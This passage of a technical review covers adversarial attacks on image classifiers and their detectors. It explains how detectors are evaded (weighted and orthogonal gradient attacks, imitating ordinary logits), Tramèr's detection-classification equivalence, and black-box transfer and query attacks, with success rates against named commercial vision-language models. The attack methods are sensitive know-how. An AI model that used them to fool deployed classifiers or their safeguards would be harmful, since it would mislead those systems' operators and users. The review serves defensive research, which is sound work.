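As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class has the highest logit exactly when the detector rejects the image. Suppose an altered panda photograph has logits of 2.5 for gibbon and 2 for panda. If D is 0.4, the extra logit is (1 + 0.4) × 2.5 = 3.5, and the combined model classifies the image as "adversarial". If a further change lowers D to −0.2, the extra logit falls to 2.0 and the model classifies the image as "gibbon". The attacker can therefore treat the classifier and detector as one model and run an ordinary targeted attack on it. Multiplying by the largest logit keeps both parts on a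 similar scale, which makes the search easier. Against a separate detector that had caught 98% of the images from an attacker unaware of it, this attack always succeeded, with a mean change of 2.31.

The table shows how four of the other detectors fared.

| Detector | Unaware attacker | Fully informed attacker: mean L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| Network reading inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, with 28% false positives | 0.169 → 0.227 |
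| Density in feature space, MNIST | Detector works | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Random dropout, MNIST | 75% caught | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Random dropout, CIFAR-10 | 95% caught | About five times larger, at 1.1 |
| 3 × 3 blur, MNIST | 80% of attacks undone | No increase |

The blur was the easiest to defeat. It acts like an extra first layer of the network, so the attacker can compute the gradient through it. The density detector worked only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images looked more typical of their new label than the original images did of theirs.

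Another detector relied on a peculiarity of the MNIST digit dataset. It measured how strongly an image contained the patterns of pixel variation that are rarest in ordinary images, and these patterns were stronger in adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the image border, which is almost always blank in ordinary digits but which the attack had altered slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no blank border. An attacker can also avoid it on MNIST by leaving the border unchanged.

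The dropout detector was the hardest to defeat. It runs the image through the network 30 times, each time with different units switched off, and rejects the image if the outputs disagree too much. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it by treating detection as an extra class, it still caught 60% of the images. The search worked poorly because the measure of disagreement used probabilities, whose scale varies too widely. They then searched for images that several copies of the network, each with different units randomly switched off, would all give the target label, and 98% of attempts succeeded. The result of the first attack had therefore overstated how well the detector resists a fully informed attacker.

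### When two goals conflict

A common way to attack a classifier and a detector together is to minimise a weighted sum,

L(x′) + λ · g(x′)

where L is the classifier's loss for the target label, g is the detector's score, negative when it accepts the image, and λ sets the balance. This sum can favour the wrong image. With λ = 1, an image with L = 3 and g = −10 has a total of −7. The detector accepts it by a wide margin, but the classifier gives the target label a probability of only 5%. An image with L = 0.1 and g = −0.5 fools both models, yet its total is −0.4, so the search prefers the failure.

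Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses its budget on a goal it has already met. A better λ might prevent it, but nobody knows the right value in advance, and it may change during the search.

They offer two remedies. The first, selective gradient descent, checks before each step whether the image has the target label. If it doesn't, the step lowers only L, and if it does, the step lowers only g. This avoids lowering L further when the image already has the target label, but when the gradients of L and g point in opposite directions, each step can undo the one before.

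Orthogonal projected gradient descent therefore also removes the part of each step that would affect the other model. While the label is still wrong for the attacker, it moves against

∇L − ( (∇L · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖² ) ∇g

and once the label is right, it swaps the roles of L and g. Take an image with two pixels, where ∇L = (3, 4) and ∇g = (−2, 0). Moving against ∇L would lower both pixel values, and lowering the first would make the detector more suspicious. The formula gives (0, 4), so the attack changes only the second pixel. A small step of this kind lowers L by 64% as much as the full step and leaves g unchanged.

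Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that nobody had yet broken, one from each family. They tried both methods on the first three, but only the orthogonal one on the steganalysis detector, which processes just one image per second:

- The honeypot defence trains the classifier so that attacks tend to fall into planted patterns, then compares an image's activations with the traces of those patterns.
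- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector checks whether a second classifier, which sees a transformed version of the image, gives a similar output.
- The steganalysis detector borrows statistics of neighbouring pixels from methods for finding messages hidden in pictures.

The table gives the share of targeted attacks that fooled both models when the detector rejected 5% of ordinary images. The last two columns show the better result where both methods were tried.

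| Detector | Original evaluation | ε = 0.01 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | At most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | At most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% |

Stricter cut-offs would not have stopped most of the attacks. Even with the detectors set to reject half of all ordinary images, between 62% and 98% of attacks at 8/255 succeeded. The steganalysis result is slightly less direct than the others, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a small neural network in place of its original classifier. For the honeypot defence and Dense Layer Analysis, the original designers confirmed that the adversarial images worked.

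Neither the selective nor the orthogonal version of the attack is always better. Against Dense Layer Analysis at ε = 0.01, the selective version succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal version 37%. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack blindly, since a future detector may need a different attack.

### Imitating ordinary images

Attackers can also evade a detector by making an adversarial image produce the readings typical of an ordinary one. This approach defeated the "odds are odd" detector, which Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann published in 2019. The detector adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. If an attacker has altered a picture of a panda so that it is classified as a gibbon, the noise partly undoes the alteration's effect, and the panda logit rises relative to the gibbon logit. Ordinary images show no such drift towards another class.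 Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann reported catching 99% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images while rejecting 1% of ordinary ones.

They had also suggested that an informed attacker might respond by computing changes that still fool the classifier, on average, after noise is added. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) tried this in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, and the detector still caught between 49% and 88% of the images at a 5% false positive rate, depending on the amount of noise. The label may stay the same when noise is added while the logits still move unusually.

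Their own attack copied the logits instead:

1. They recorded the average logits of ordinary images with the target label, both with and without added noise.
2. They searched within the 8/255 budget for a version of the attacked image whose logits were close to both averages.

The detector caught at most 2.2% of these adversarial images when its cut-off was set to reject 5% of ordinary ones. It therefore rejected the adversarial images less often than ordinary images.

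Hosseini and colleagues next trained a new detector on the imitations, and it caught 62.7% of them. An attack aimed at the new detector reduced the detection rate to 1.7%. They then repeated the cycle of attacking and retraining the detector 25 times. The final version caught 83.1% of the original imitations but only 2.9% of images made to evade it. Each round had trained it to recognise the previous attacks, but the attacker could still find new ones.

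### Detectors from 2026

Newer detectors use richer signals, and some of their designers now report attacks aimed at the detectors. Two of these detectors protect vision-language models, which relate images to text.

In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measure how strongly an image matches 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. They summarise the responses in 43 numbers, some of which describe how the responses change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network then uses these numbers to classify the image as adversarial or not. The idea is that an attack may produce a convincing match with one label but disturb the wider pattern of responses.

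*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal activity into separate features. Its detector, SAEgis, selects the 256 features that attacked images activate more than ordinary images do, and rejects an image if too many of these are active.

A detector that reads a classifier's internal activity stops working when the owner replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) represents this activity at four depths as connected points in a graph. When the classifier changes, GraphRectify keeps the part of the detector that reads the graph and trains only an adapter for the new network.

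In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a statistical test on a batch of images together. They compare the batch with a reference set of ordinary images on how widely the features spread and how those features respond to noise. To set the cut-off, they shuffle the two sets together many times and record how large a difference arises by chance.

The fifth, from November 2026, is the verifier in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026). The table lists the results for all five.

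| Detector | Attacks not aimed at it | Attacks aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Response profiles, CIFAR-10 | AUC 0.986 to 0.999 | AUC 0.769 to 0.824 |
| SAEgis, layers combined | Average F1 of 97.3, or 94.4 on a new kind of image | None reported |
| GraphRectify, three datasets | None reported | AUC 0.877, accuracy 70.8% |
| USAD, batches of ten | Nearly every batch caught at ε = 4/255 | Robust, according to Zhou and colleagues |
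| Verifier, CIFAR-10 | None reported | About 57% of L∞ and 96% of L2 attacks bypass it |

The response-profile detector is the only one of the five with comparable figures in both columns. It gave an adversarial image a lower suspicion score than an ordinary one in about one in 100 comparisons when the attack was not designed to evade it, and in about one in five when the attack was. It still did better than four older distance-based detectors under the same procedure. However, Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe the evasion attack only briefly and do not say how many images got past a fixed cut-off.

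SAEgis has the least evidence behind it. Each test used only 100 adversarial and 100 ordinary images. On one dataset, the detector's simplest version, which uses one layer, caught only 35% of the images from one attack when its features had been chosen using another. Combining three layers raised this to 99%, but neither attack was designed to evade the detector. An attacker with access to the model could try to suppress the detector's 256 features directly, and the paper reports no test of this.

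GraphRectify's AUC may be too high because of how its designers attacked it. Their attack gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector, and adding the two goals together this way can waste the perturbation budget. A single FGSM step evaded the detector better (AUC 0.836) than 100 steps of a more elaborate attack (AUC 0.912). Athalye and colleagues list a single-step attack beating an iterated one as a warning sign. The extra steps may have kept working on the classifier after it was already fooled. A selective or orthogonal attack would be a better test.

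In 2017, Carlini and Wagner found that an earlier statistical test could not tell sets of adversarial images from ordinary ones, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A newer version that compares a classifier's internal features catches 91% of batches of 100 but only 59% of batches of 20, according to Zhou and colleagues. USAD, which compares a batch with a reference set, needs about ten images. However, an alarm shows only that the batch differs from the reference set, and a harmless change in what users photograph can also cause one. The test does not identify which image is adversarial, and it has less evidence if an attacker sends just one.

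### A verifier trained against its own attackers

The November 2026 verifier takes the lesson of 2017 most seriously, because its training includes attacks on the detector itself. The original classifier stays fixed and labels the image. The verifier begins as a copy of it and learns from images that push the classifier towards a wrong label and the verifier away from the right one. The suspicion score is

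A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the classifier's label)

If the classifier's label is "gibbon" and the verifier gives "gibbon" a probability of 3%, the score is 0.97. Each label has its own cut-off, set so that the verifier rejects about 5% of ordinary images. An attacker therefore has to push two networks towards the same wrong label, one of which was trained to resist attacks.

For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far identified up to 256 internal activations that best separated genuine members from impostors, which they call an activation signature. For training, they also favoured adversarial images that matched the target class's signature. The finished verifier does not use the signatures.

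On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, 57.2% of successful targeted PGD attacks got past the verifier. The figure was almost the same for two other L∞ attacks that were not used in training, so the verifier's detection ability was not specific to one attack algorithm. Four simpler detectors let through 98% to 100% of attacks when Vashagh and Razavi-Far targeted each detector directly.

Almost all of the improvement came from training against adaptive attacks. Without that training, 99.8% of attacks succeeded. The signatures made the verifier more accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but easier to evade. Only 51.1% of PGD attacks bypassed a version trained without the signatures.

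Under an L2 attack with a limit of 3.0, 95.6% of the images bypassed the verifier. This limit is well above 1.74, the L2 length of the largest change allowed in the L∞ tests, and the verifier had been trained only on L∞ changes. Its resistance does not extend to this larger budget, but the result does not show whether the size or the kind of change matters more.

Even in the L∞ result, the verifier is far from reliable. It detects 39% of PGD attacks when the cut-off is set to reject 5% of ordinary images, and 22% when it is set to reject 1%.

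### The common cause

Most of these detectors failed because they look for traits that existing attacks produce but do not need to fool the classifier. For example, an adversarial digit can have a blank border, and an image misclassified as a gibbon can have the same logits as an image of a real gibbon. Hosseini and colleagues argue that, for defences in general, if a classifier can work well without a property, an attacker can usually reproduce or remove that property while keeping the false label.

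An attacker can also change an image in many ways. For a small change, a detector with a single score rules out movement along only one of the 3,072 directions in which a CIFAR-10 image can change. This makes the attack much harder only if it depends heavily on that direction. Using a second network as the detector gives the attacker another score to control, but that network tends to be as sensitive to small changes as the classifier.

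Designers often missed this because they tested on a fixed collection of adversarial images, which measures only how well the detector recognises those particular attacks. Testing against an informed attacker is better but can still fail if the attack is badly built, as the first attack on the dropout detector was. Obfuscated gradients can also hide weaknesses in a detector, as they do in a classifier.

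### What a detector can still do

The best argument for detectors is that they can be useful without stopping every attacker. They can catch people who reuse published attacks without adapting them, and they can make the remaining attacks harder to carry out. There is good evidence that detectors catch unadapted attacks. Even in Carlini and Wagner's critical study, the dropout detector caught 95% of them on CIFAR-10.

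How much a detector hinders an attacker depends on the attacker's constraints. On CIFAR-10, evading the dropout detector required changes about five times larger, but people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors not completely broken. On MNIST, the changes needed to evade the dropout and density detectors were almost noticeable, which could matter if a person also checks the images.

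Computing time is a much weaker obstacle. Bryniarski and colleagues' attacks took a few minutes on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and a few hours for ImageNet. Working out how to attack an unfamiliar detector used to require an expert, but AI agents can now do some of that work.

Access to the detector matters more. The verifier catches 43% of L∞ attacks, but an attacker who has its parameters can test images privately and submit only those that pass, which takes little more than extra computation. An attacker without the parameters has to submit an image to find out whether it passes, and a rejection may alert the operator. Keeping the parameters secret helps the operator less if an attacker can train a good substitute, as Carlini and Wagner did for the eleventh-class detector. The operator also has to accept false alarms, which are frequent at the 5% false-alarm rate used in many of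 these tests.

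## Is detecting an adversarial image easier than classifying it correctly?

In 2022, Tramèr proved that not having to name what an image shows gives a detector only a limited advantage over a classifier. Given a detector that withstands changes up to size ε, anyone with unlimited computing time can build a classifier that never rejects an image and withstands changes up to ε/2. The reverse also holds, so the two tasks are equally hard apart from computing time and a factor of two in the size of the change.

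### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as one function f, which returns either a label or "reject". The risk of f is the share of unaltered images that it rejects or labels wrongly. Its robust risk with rejection also includes images that f labels correctly when unaltered but labels wrongly in at least one altered version within ε. Rejecting an altered version does not count as an error. Robust accuracy with rejection is 1 minus the robust risk with rejection.

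Suppose f has risk a, and robust risk with rejection b at distance ε. The theorem gives a classifier with risk at most a, and robust risk at most b at distance ε/2. It works as follows:

1. Run f on the incoming image. If f accepts it, return the label.
2. If f rejects it, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that f accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

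To see why this works, suppose f is robust up to 8 levels per pixel value on a panda photograph, and an attacker may change each value by up to 4. The search covers images within 4 levels of the attacked one, so by the triangle inequality each is within 4 + 4 = 8 levels of the original, and f either rejects it or labels it "panda". The search always finds an image that f accepts, because f accepts the original photograph, which is within 4 levels of the attacked one. For example, if the attack moves a pixel value from 120 to 124, the search covers 120 to 128, which includes the original value and stays within 8 levels of it.

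The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where f is robust at ε. On unaltered images, it gives the same label as f whenever f gives one, so it makes no more errors than f.

The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so the only valid words are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two of the three bits, the receiver gets an invalid word and knows there was an error. If noise flips only one, the receiver can also correct the error by choosing the nearer valid word, so 001 becomes 000. In Tramèr's construction, the original photographs correspond to valid words and the attack corresponds to noise.

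### From a classifier to a detector

For the converse, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. If an attacker changes the panda photograph by up to ε and this detector accepts the result as a gibbon, then every image within ε/2 of the result is labelled "gibbon", including the image halfway back to the original. That halfway image is also within ε/2 of the original, so the classifier was not robust on that photograph after all.

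Building a detector from a classifier this way lowers clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects unaltered images that lie close to a boundary between classes. Its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. *MeanSparse* (2024) tested a small ResNet-18 trained on adversarial examples, which classified 84.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, 68.9% under attack at 4/255 and 49.1% at 8/255. If those figures are accurate, a detector built from this network would have 68.9% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255, almost 20 points more than the network alone, but its clean accuracy would fall from 84.6% to 68.9%.

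Choosing which images to reject in a different way might reduce this drawback, but *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that no algorithm for choosing them can eliminate the trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness.

### Checking published claims

Tramèr offers the theorem as a plausibility check on detection results, which are hard to judge because few people know what a good detector should achieve. If a paper reported 90% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the theorem would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best one trained without extra data had reached about 79%. Either the detector's designers would have made an unreported breakthrough in classification, or their attack was too weak.

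The best robust accuracy at 4/255 is higher today, but no standard ranking gives it. The RobustBench tables that Bunzel analysed cover L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 models only at 8/255. The 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, so its accuracy at 4/255 lies between the two. For the ResNet-18, 44% of the drop in accuracy between clean images and 8/255 had occurred by 4/255. If the larger model behaves similarly, its robust accuracy at 4/255 is about 85%. This rough estimate suggests that the imaginary detector would now imply a lead of about 5 points instead of 11.

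Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Many papers give a false positive rate and a false negative rate, the share of adversarial images that the detector accepts. From these he calculated a cautious lower limit on what each paper claimed:

robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate + ordinary error)

A detector by Raghuram and colleagues had detection error rates of 20% and 19% on CIFAR-10 against attacks within an L2 distance of 4.0, and an ordinary classification error of 5%. Subtracting all three from 100% implies that a classifier could reach at least 56% robust accuracy at half that distance, 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% robust accuracy at 2.0.

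Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. The exceptions were Roth and colleagues' "odds are odd" detector and one by Jha and colleagues. The table compares these two with detectors by Raghuram and colleagues, Miller and colleagues, and Hendrycks and Gimpel.

| Detector | Test | Claimed accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
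| Miller | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | At least 76% | 30% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |
| Jha | ImageNet, L∞ 2/255 | At least 30% | 55% |

Some of the claims were impossible for the simpler reason that the attacker was allowed to change the images too much. Raghuram and colleagues also tested their detector on MNIST digits, where the attacker could change each image by a distance of up to 8.9. That is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so the attacker could often replace a 3 with a genuine 7, which a detector should accept.

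Tramèr chose the audited detectors partly because their results were easy to convert, so they are not a random sample. He also treated results against fixed attacks as claims about the worst case, which some designers may not have intended. A detector can also pass the check and still fail, as Roth and colleagues' detector did. Hosseini and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to about 2%.

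The check is still useful for newer work. The November 2026 verifier let through 57% of L∞ attacks at 8/255 with a 5% false positive rate, so the formula implies a classifier with less than 38% robust accuracy at 4/255. Existing classifiers easily exceed that, so the result is believable.

Weak attacks can't distort comparisons between certified defences. A certified classifier from 2020 had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector from 2021 had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255, so at double the budget it came within two points of the classifier both times. Two pairs of results are not much evidence, though they fit the factor of two closely. Tramèr also notes that the theorem means less for certified defences, because a computer with unlimited time could certify any classifier by trying every altered image.

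### Where the argument is weaker

Nobody can run the constructed classifier. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 4 levels in either direction, there are up to 9³⁰⁷² images to search, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A gradient search would be faster but might miss the images the detector accepts. A good detector could therefore exist without giving anyone a practical classifier.

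Tramèr replies that a lack of data, rather than computation, seems to limit robust classifiers, as Schmidt and colleagues had proved for a simple problem. Adversarial training can also reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones. If extra computation doesn't help, an impractical classifier that beats all known ones would be almost as surprising as a practical one.

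This reply is less convincing than it was in 2022, because researchers can now use extra computation to generate training data with diffusion models, as Bartoldson and colleagues did for their model. But the classifier in the theorem uses its extra computation on each incoming image, after training has ended, and the benefits of better training data do not show that computation at that stage would help.

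The theorem also counts every mislabelled image within the budget, even if finding it would take more computing power than any real attacker has. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, cite earlier work by Garg and colleagues, who used digital signatures to build classifiers that an attacker could fool with unlimited computing power but not with a realistic amount. Ordinary photographs carry no such signatures, and attackers have generally found it easy to evade detectors for such photographs.

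The proof also applies only to distance measures that satisfy the triangle inequality. L2 and L∞ distance satisfy it, but the usual measure of an adversarial patch's size, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not. For example, a small patch in the top corner of an image and another in the bottom corner do not combine into one patch of twice the size.

A factor of two in the perturbation budget can make a large difference. The ResNet-18 in *MeanSparse* had 12.0% robust accuracy at 16/255 but 49.1% at 8/255, so a detector could in principle gain 37 points at the larger budget. An L∞ budget of 0.5 on MNIST is a more extreme case. The attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square, which a detector can reject, but a classifier that must answer will be right for at most one of the ten digits. At half that budget, a classifier in Tramèr's audit had 94% robust accuracy,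 so by the converse, a detector with 94% would be possible at 0.5.

### What the option to reject can gain

Researchers were already rejecting images close to a boundary between classes before the theorem appeared. Laidlaw (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, used this method as a baseline and reported better results from training the classifier and its rejection region together.

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that Tramèr's definition penalises rejection too little. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over. They tested CCAT, a 2020 detector that had 75.5% robust accuracy with rejection on MNIST when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.4. For 99.3% of the test images, CCAT rejected at least one version in which no pixel value had changed by more than 0.02. An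 attacker who only wanted to stop the system from working could use such small changes to trigger rejections.

They therefore count it as an error to reject a change smaller than some share s of the budget. Their detector rejects images within mε of the classifier's boundary, and they prove that its error is no higher than the classifier's robust error at the larger of

(s + m)ε and (1 − m)ε

With s = 0 and m = ½, both are ε/2, as in Tramèr's converse. If the detector must label changes up to half the budget correctly, then s = ½, and the best choice is m = ¼, which gives ¾ε. For a budget of 8/255, the classifier must then be robust at 6/255. The ResNet-18 had 59.0% robust accuracy there, compared with 49.1% at 8/255, so the option to reject could add about 10 percentage points even when rejecting small changes is penalised. Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, but the same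 reasoning works for ten.

Their practical version replaces the exhaustive search with ten steps of PGD. It searches within about 1.4 levels of the incoming image for one that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the incoming image if it finds one. With the cut-off set to reject about 5% of correctly classified ordinary images, it had 57.1% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under attacks designed against it. Rejecting low-confidence images instead gave 50.0% with the same training method. The result stayed at 57.1% when rejecting an image changed by up to a tenth of the attack budget counted as an error. CCAT fell from 27.7% to zero when this rule covered only changes of up to a twentieth of the budget.

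A defender may gain more by also waiting to see the test images before finishing the training, an approach called transduction. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, trained a network on labelled images and on the unlabelled, possibly attacked test images, then rejected inputs near its boundaries. They reported these results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Defence | Robust accuracy |
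|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.8% |
| With rejection | 63.4% |
| Best method with transduction only | 54.1% |
| With both | 73.9% |

The 73.9% is below the 79% limit that Tramèr's check implied at the time. But the attacker in this test has to work on substitutes, because the final network finishes training only after the attack. That may explain much of the gain. When Palumbo and colleagues left the test images out of the training but kept the rest of the procedure, accuracy was still 72.5%. The benefit of rejection alone is also uncertain. Another comparison in the paper, which uses the same kind of attack on an adversarially trained network with rejection, gives 45.8% instead of 63.4%. Many services also cannot retrain first, because they have to answer each image as it arrives.

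Gluch and colleagues drop the distance limit, so the attacker may submit any input, but both sides have limited computing power. In one of their examples, detecting the attack and classifying the input are the same problem. Each ordinary input contains its label, 0 or 1, once in plain form and once encrypted. The attacker submits an input whose plain label is random and whose encrypted label is correct. Without the key, nobody can tell whether the two labels agree, and anyone who could tell would also know the input's correct label.

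Gluch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all defenders of limited size or a defence that correctly labels or flags the attacker's inputs. This holds if the stronger side has roughly the square of the other's resources. The proof relies on each input having only one correct label, so when two models disagree, at least one is wrong and the input can be flagged. Generative tasks can have many correct answers, and the researchers constructed one that has neither such an attack nor such a defence when the gap in resources is smaller.

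On the same artificial task, a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input is provably stronger than any fixed model. Tramèr had left open whether such computation could help in principle. The proof shows that it can, but it depends on cryptography built into the task. For images, Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Croce and colleagues re-tested defences that do extra computation on each input. None improved on fixed defences, and all of them increased the computation needed for classification.

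## How do attacks work without access to the model, and can a service recognise them by their queries?

A black-box attacker can make adversarial images on a substitute model and use them against the real one, or can send altered images to the real model and use its outputs to refine them. The second method usually takes hundreds or thousands of queries about nearly the same picture. A service can store past queries and look for such runs, which is called stateful detection. This stops attackers who don't plan for it, but most published versions have been beaten by attackers who do. It also cannot detect an attack computed entirely on a substitute model.

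### Transfer from substitute models

An attacker with a substitute model can follow its gradients, but some of the weaknesses the attack finds may not exist in the target model. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) tested this on CIFAR-10, using a substitute trained on the same images as the target. No pixel value could change by more than 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255. The Carlini–Wagner attack made the target return a wrong label for 59% of the images, but the label the attacker wanted for only 19%.

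Attackers improve these odds by computing a single change against several substitutes. Suppose each substitute's gradient is the sum of a part that all models share, of length 1, and a part specific to that substitute, of length 2, that points in an unrelated direction. One substitute's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the shared part. Averaging five gradients keeps the shared part at length 1 but shrinks the specific part to 2/√5, or about 0.89, which raises the similarity to 0.75. The change to the image therefore relies more on weaknesses that an unseen model is likely to share.

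### Tests on commercial models

Recent tests on commercial systems have focused on vision-language models. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five open models as substitutes, three of them versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. They paired each of 1,000 photographs with a different target picture, then changed the photograph by up to 16/255 so that the substitutes represented it much as they represented the target.

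They asked each commercial model to describe the altered photograph and the target picture in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then rated how similar the two descriptions were, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives the August 2026 results for their attack and two earlier ones, all run with the same substitutes and budget.

| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
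|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

These rates depend heavily on the attack. On six slightly older commercial models, the new method averaged 75%, while an earlier one with the same substitutes and budget succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Because the earlier method succeeded so rarely, descriptions of two unrelated pictures probably almost never reach the 0.5 rating by chance.

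Much of the new attack's strength comes from varying the image while computing the change. In a smaller test with 100 pairs, it averaged 85.5% with simulated shifts in brightness and colour, and 67.5% without them. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) likewise reports that plain transfer works less well on commercial models, and attacks them using several substitute models and varied inputs.

Newer models are not always harder to fool. In Jia and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash, although the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 5 did somewhat better than their predecessors. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also found an improvement, with small GPT-5 models resisting altered image-text pairs better than small GPT-4.1 models.

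A budget of 16/255 is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, and people sometimes notice changes of that size. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which introduced M-Attack-V2, participants judged 32% of that attack's images to be altered, compared with 84% of those from an older attack. Compressing the images as JPEGs lowered the success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack only from 85.5% to 80.3%, though the best of six cleaning methods lowered it to 58.7%.

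### Estimating a direction from scores

Some services return a score for each possible label, or, in the case of face matching, a similarity score. An attacker can use the scores to estimate the gradient without seeing the model. The NES attack, named after natural evolution strategies, adds many random patterns to the image and records how the loss responds to each. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, give its estimate as

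∇L(x) ≈ (1/σn) Σᵢ L(x + σuᵢ, y) uᵢ

where each uᵢ is a random pattern, σ is a small number that sets its strength and n is the number of patterns. Patterns that raise the loss get more weight in the sum, so the result points roughly in the direction of higher loss. The attacker takes a PGD step in that direction and estimates again. More patterns give a better estimate, but each one costs a query.

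The Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, changes the pixel values in a randomly chosen square by the maximum allowed amount and keeps the change if it moves the model's scores closer to a misclassification. The squares shrink as the attack proceeds. The attack can need very few queries if any wrong label will do. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 98% of images with an average of 67 queries, about 50 of which were used to find out how a defence worked.

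### Walking along the boundary with labels alone

If the service returns only a label, most small changes to a photograph leave the label the same, which gives the attacker no information. Label-based attacks therefore search at the boundary between two classes, where small changes do alter the label. They start from a picture that already has the label the attacker wants, such as a photograph of a gibbon, and make it more like the panda photograph while keeping the label "gibbon".

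The Boundary Attack does this with two kinds of small step. It first moves sideways in a random direction, then moves closer to the original photograph, and keeps only steps that preserve the wrong label. HopSkipJump uses its queries more efficiently by repeating three operations:

1. It searches the line between the current picture and the original for the boundary, halving the interval each time. Ten halvings narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its length.
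2. It sends random variations of the picture at the boundary and records which ones keep the wrong label. Their average shows which direction leads away from the boundary.
3. It takes a step in that direction, halving the step until the picture has the wrong label again.

In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran these attacks with randomly chosen target labels and a budget of 0.05. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed without a defence.

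| Attack | What the service returns | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 1,961 | 10,213 |
| NES, label-only version | Label | 6,447 | Most unfinished after 100,000 |
| Boundary | Label | 2,076 | 69,509 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 957 | 12,625 |

HopSkipJump seems to need fewer queries than NES on CIFAR-10 despite having less information, but the two had different limits. NES had to stay within an L∞ budget, while HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack had an L2 budget scaled to image size. When Chen and colleagues gave the Boundary Attack an L∞ budget of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, it averaged 14,720 queries, about seven times the median in the table.

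Transfer attacks need no queries but often fail, whereas query attacks on an undefended model usually succeed if the attacker can send enough queries. Query attacks are also cheap. Feng and colleagues give typical prices of $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so HopSkipJump's 12,625 queries on ImageNet would cost between $13 and $19.

### Looking for runs of similar queries

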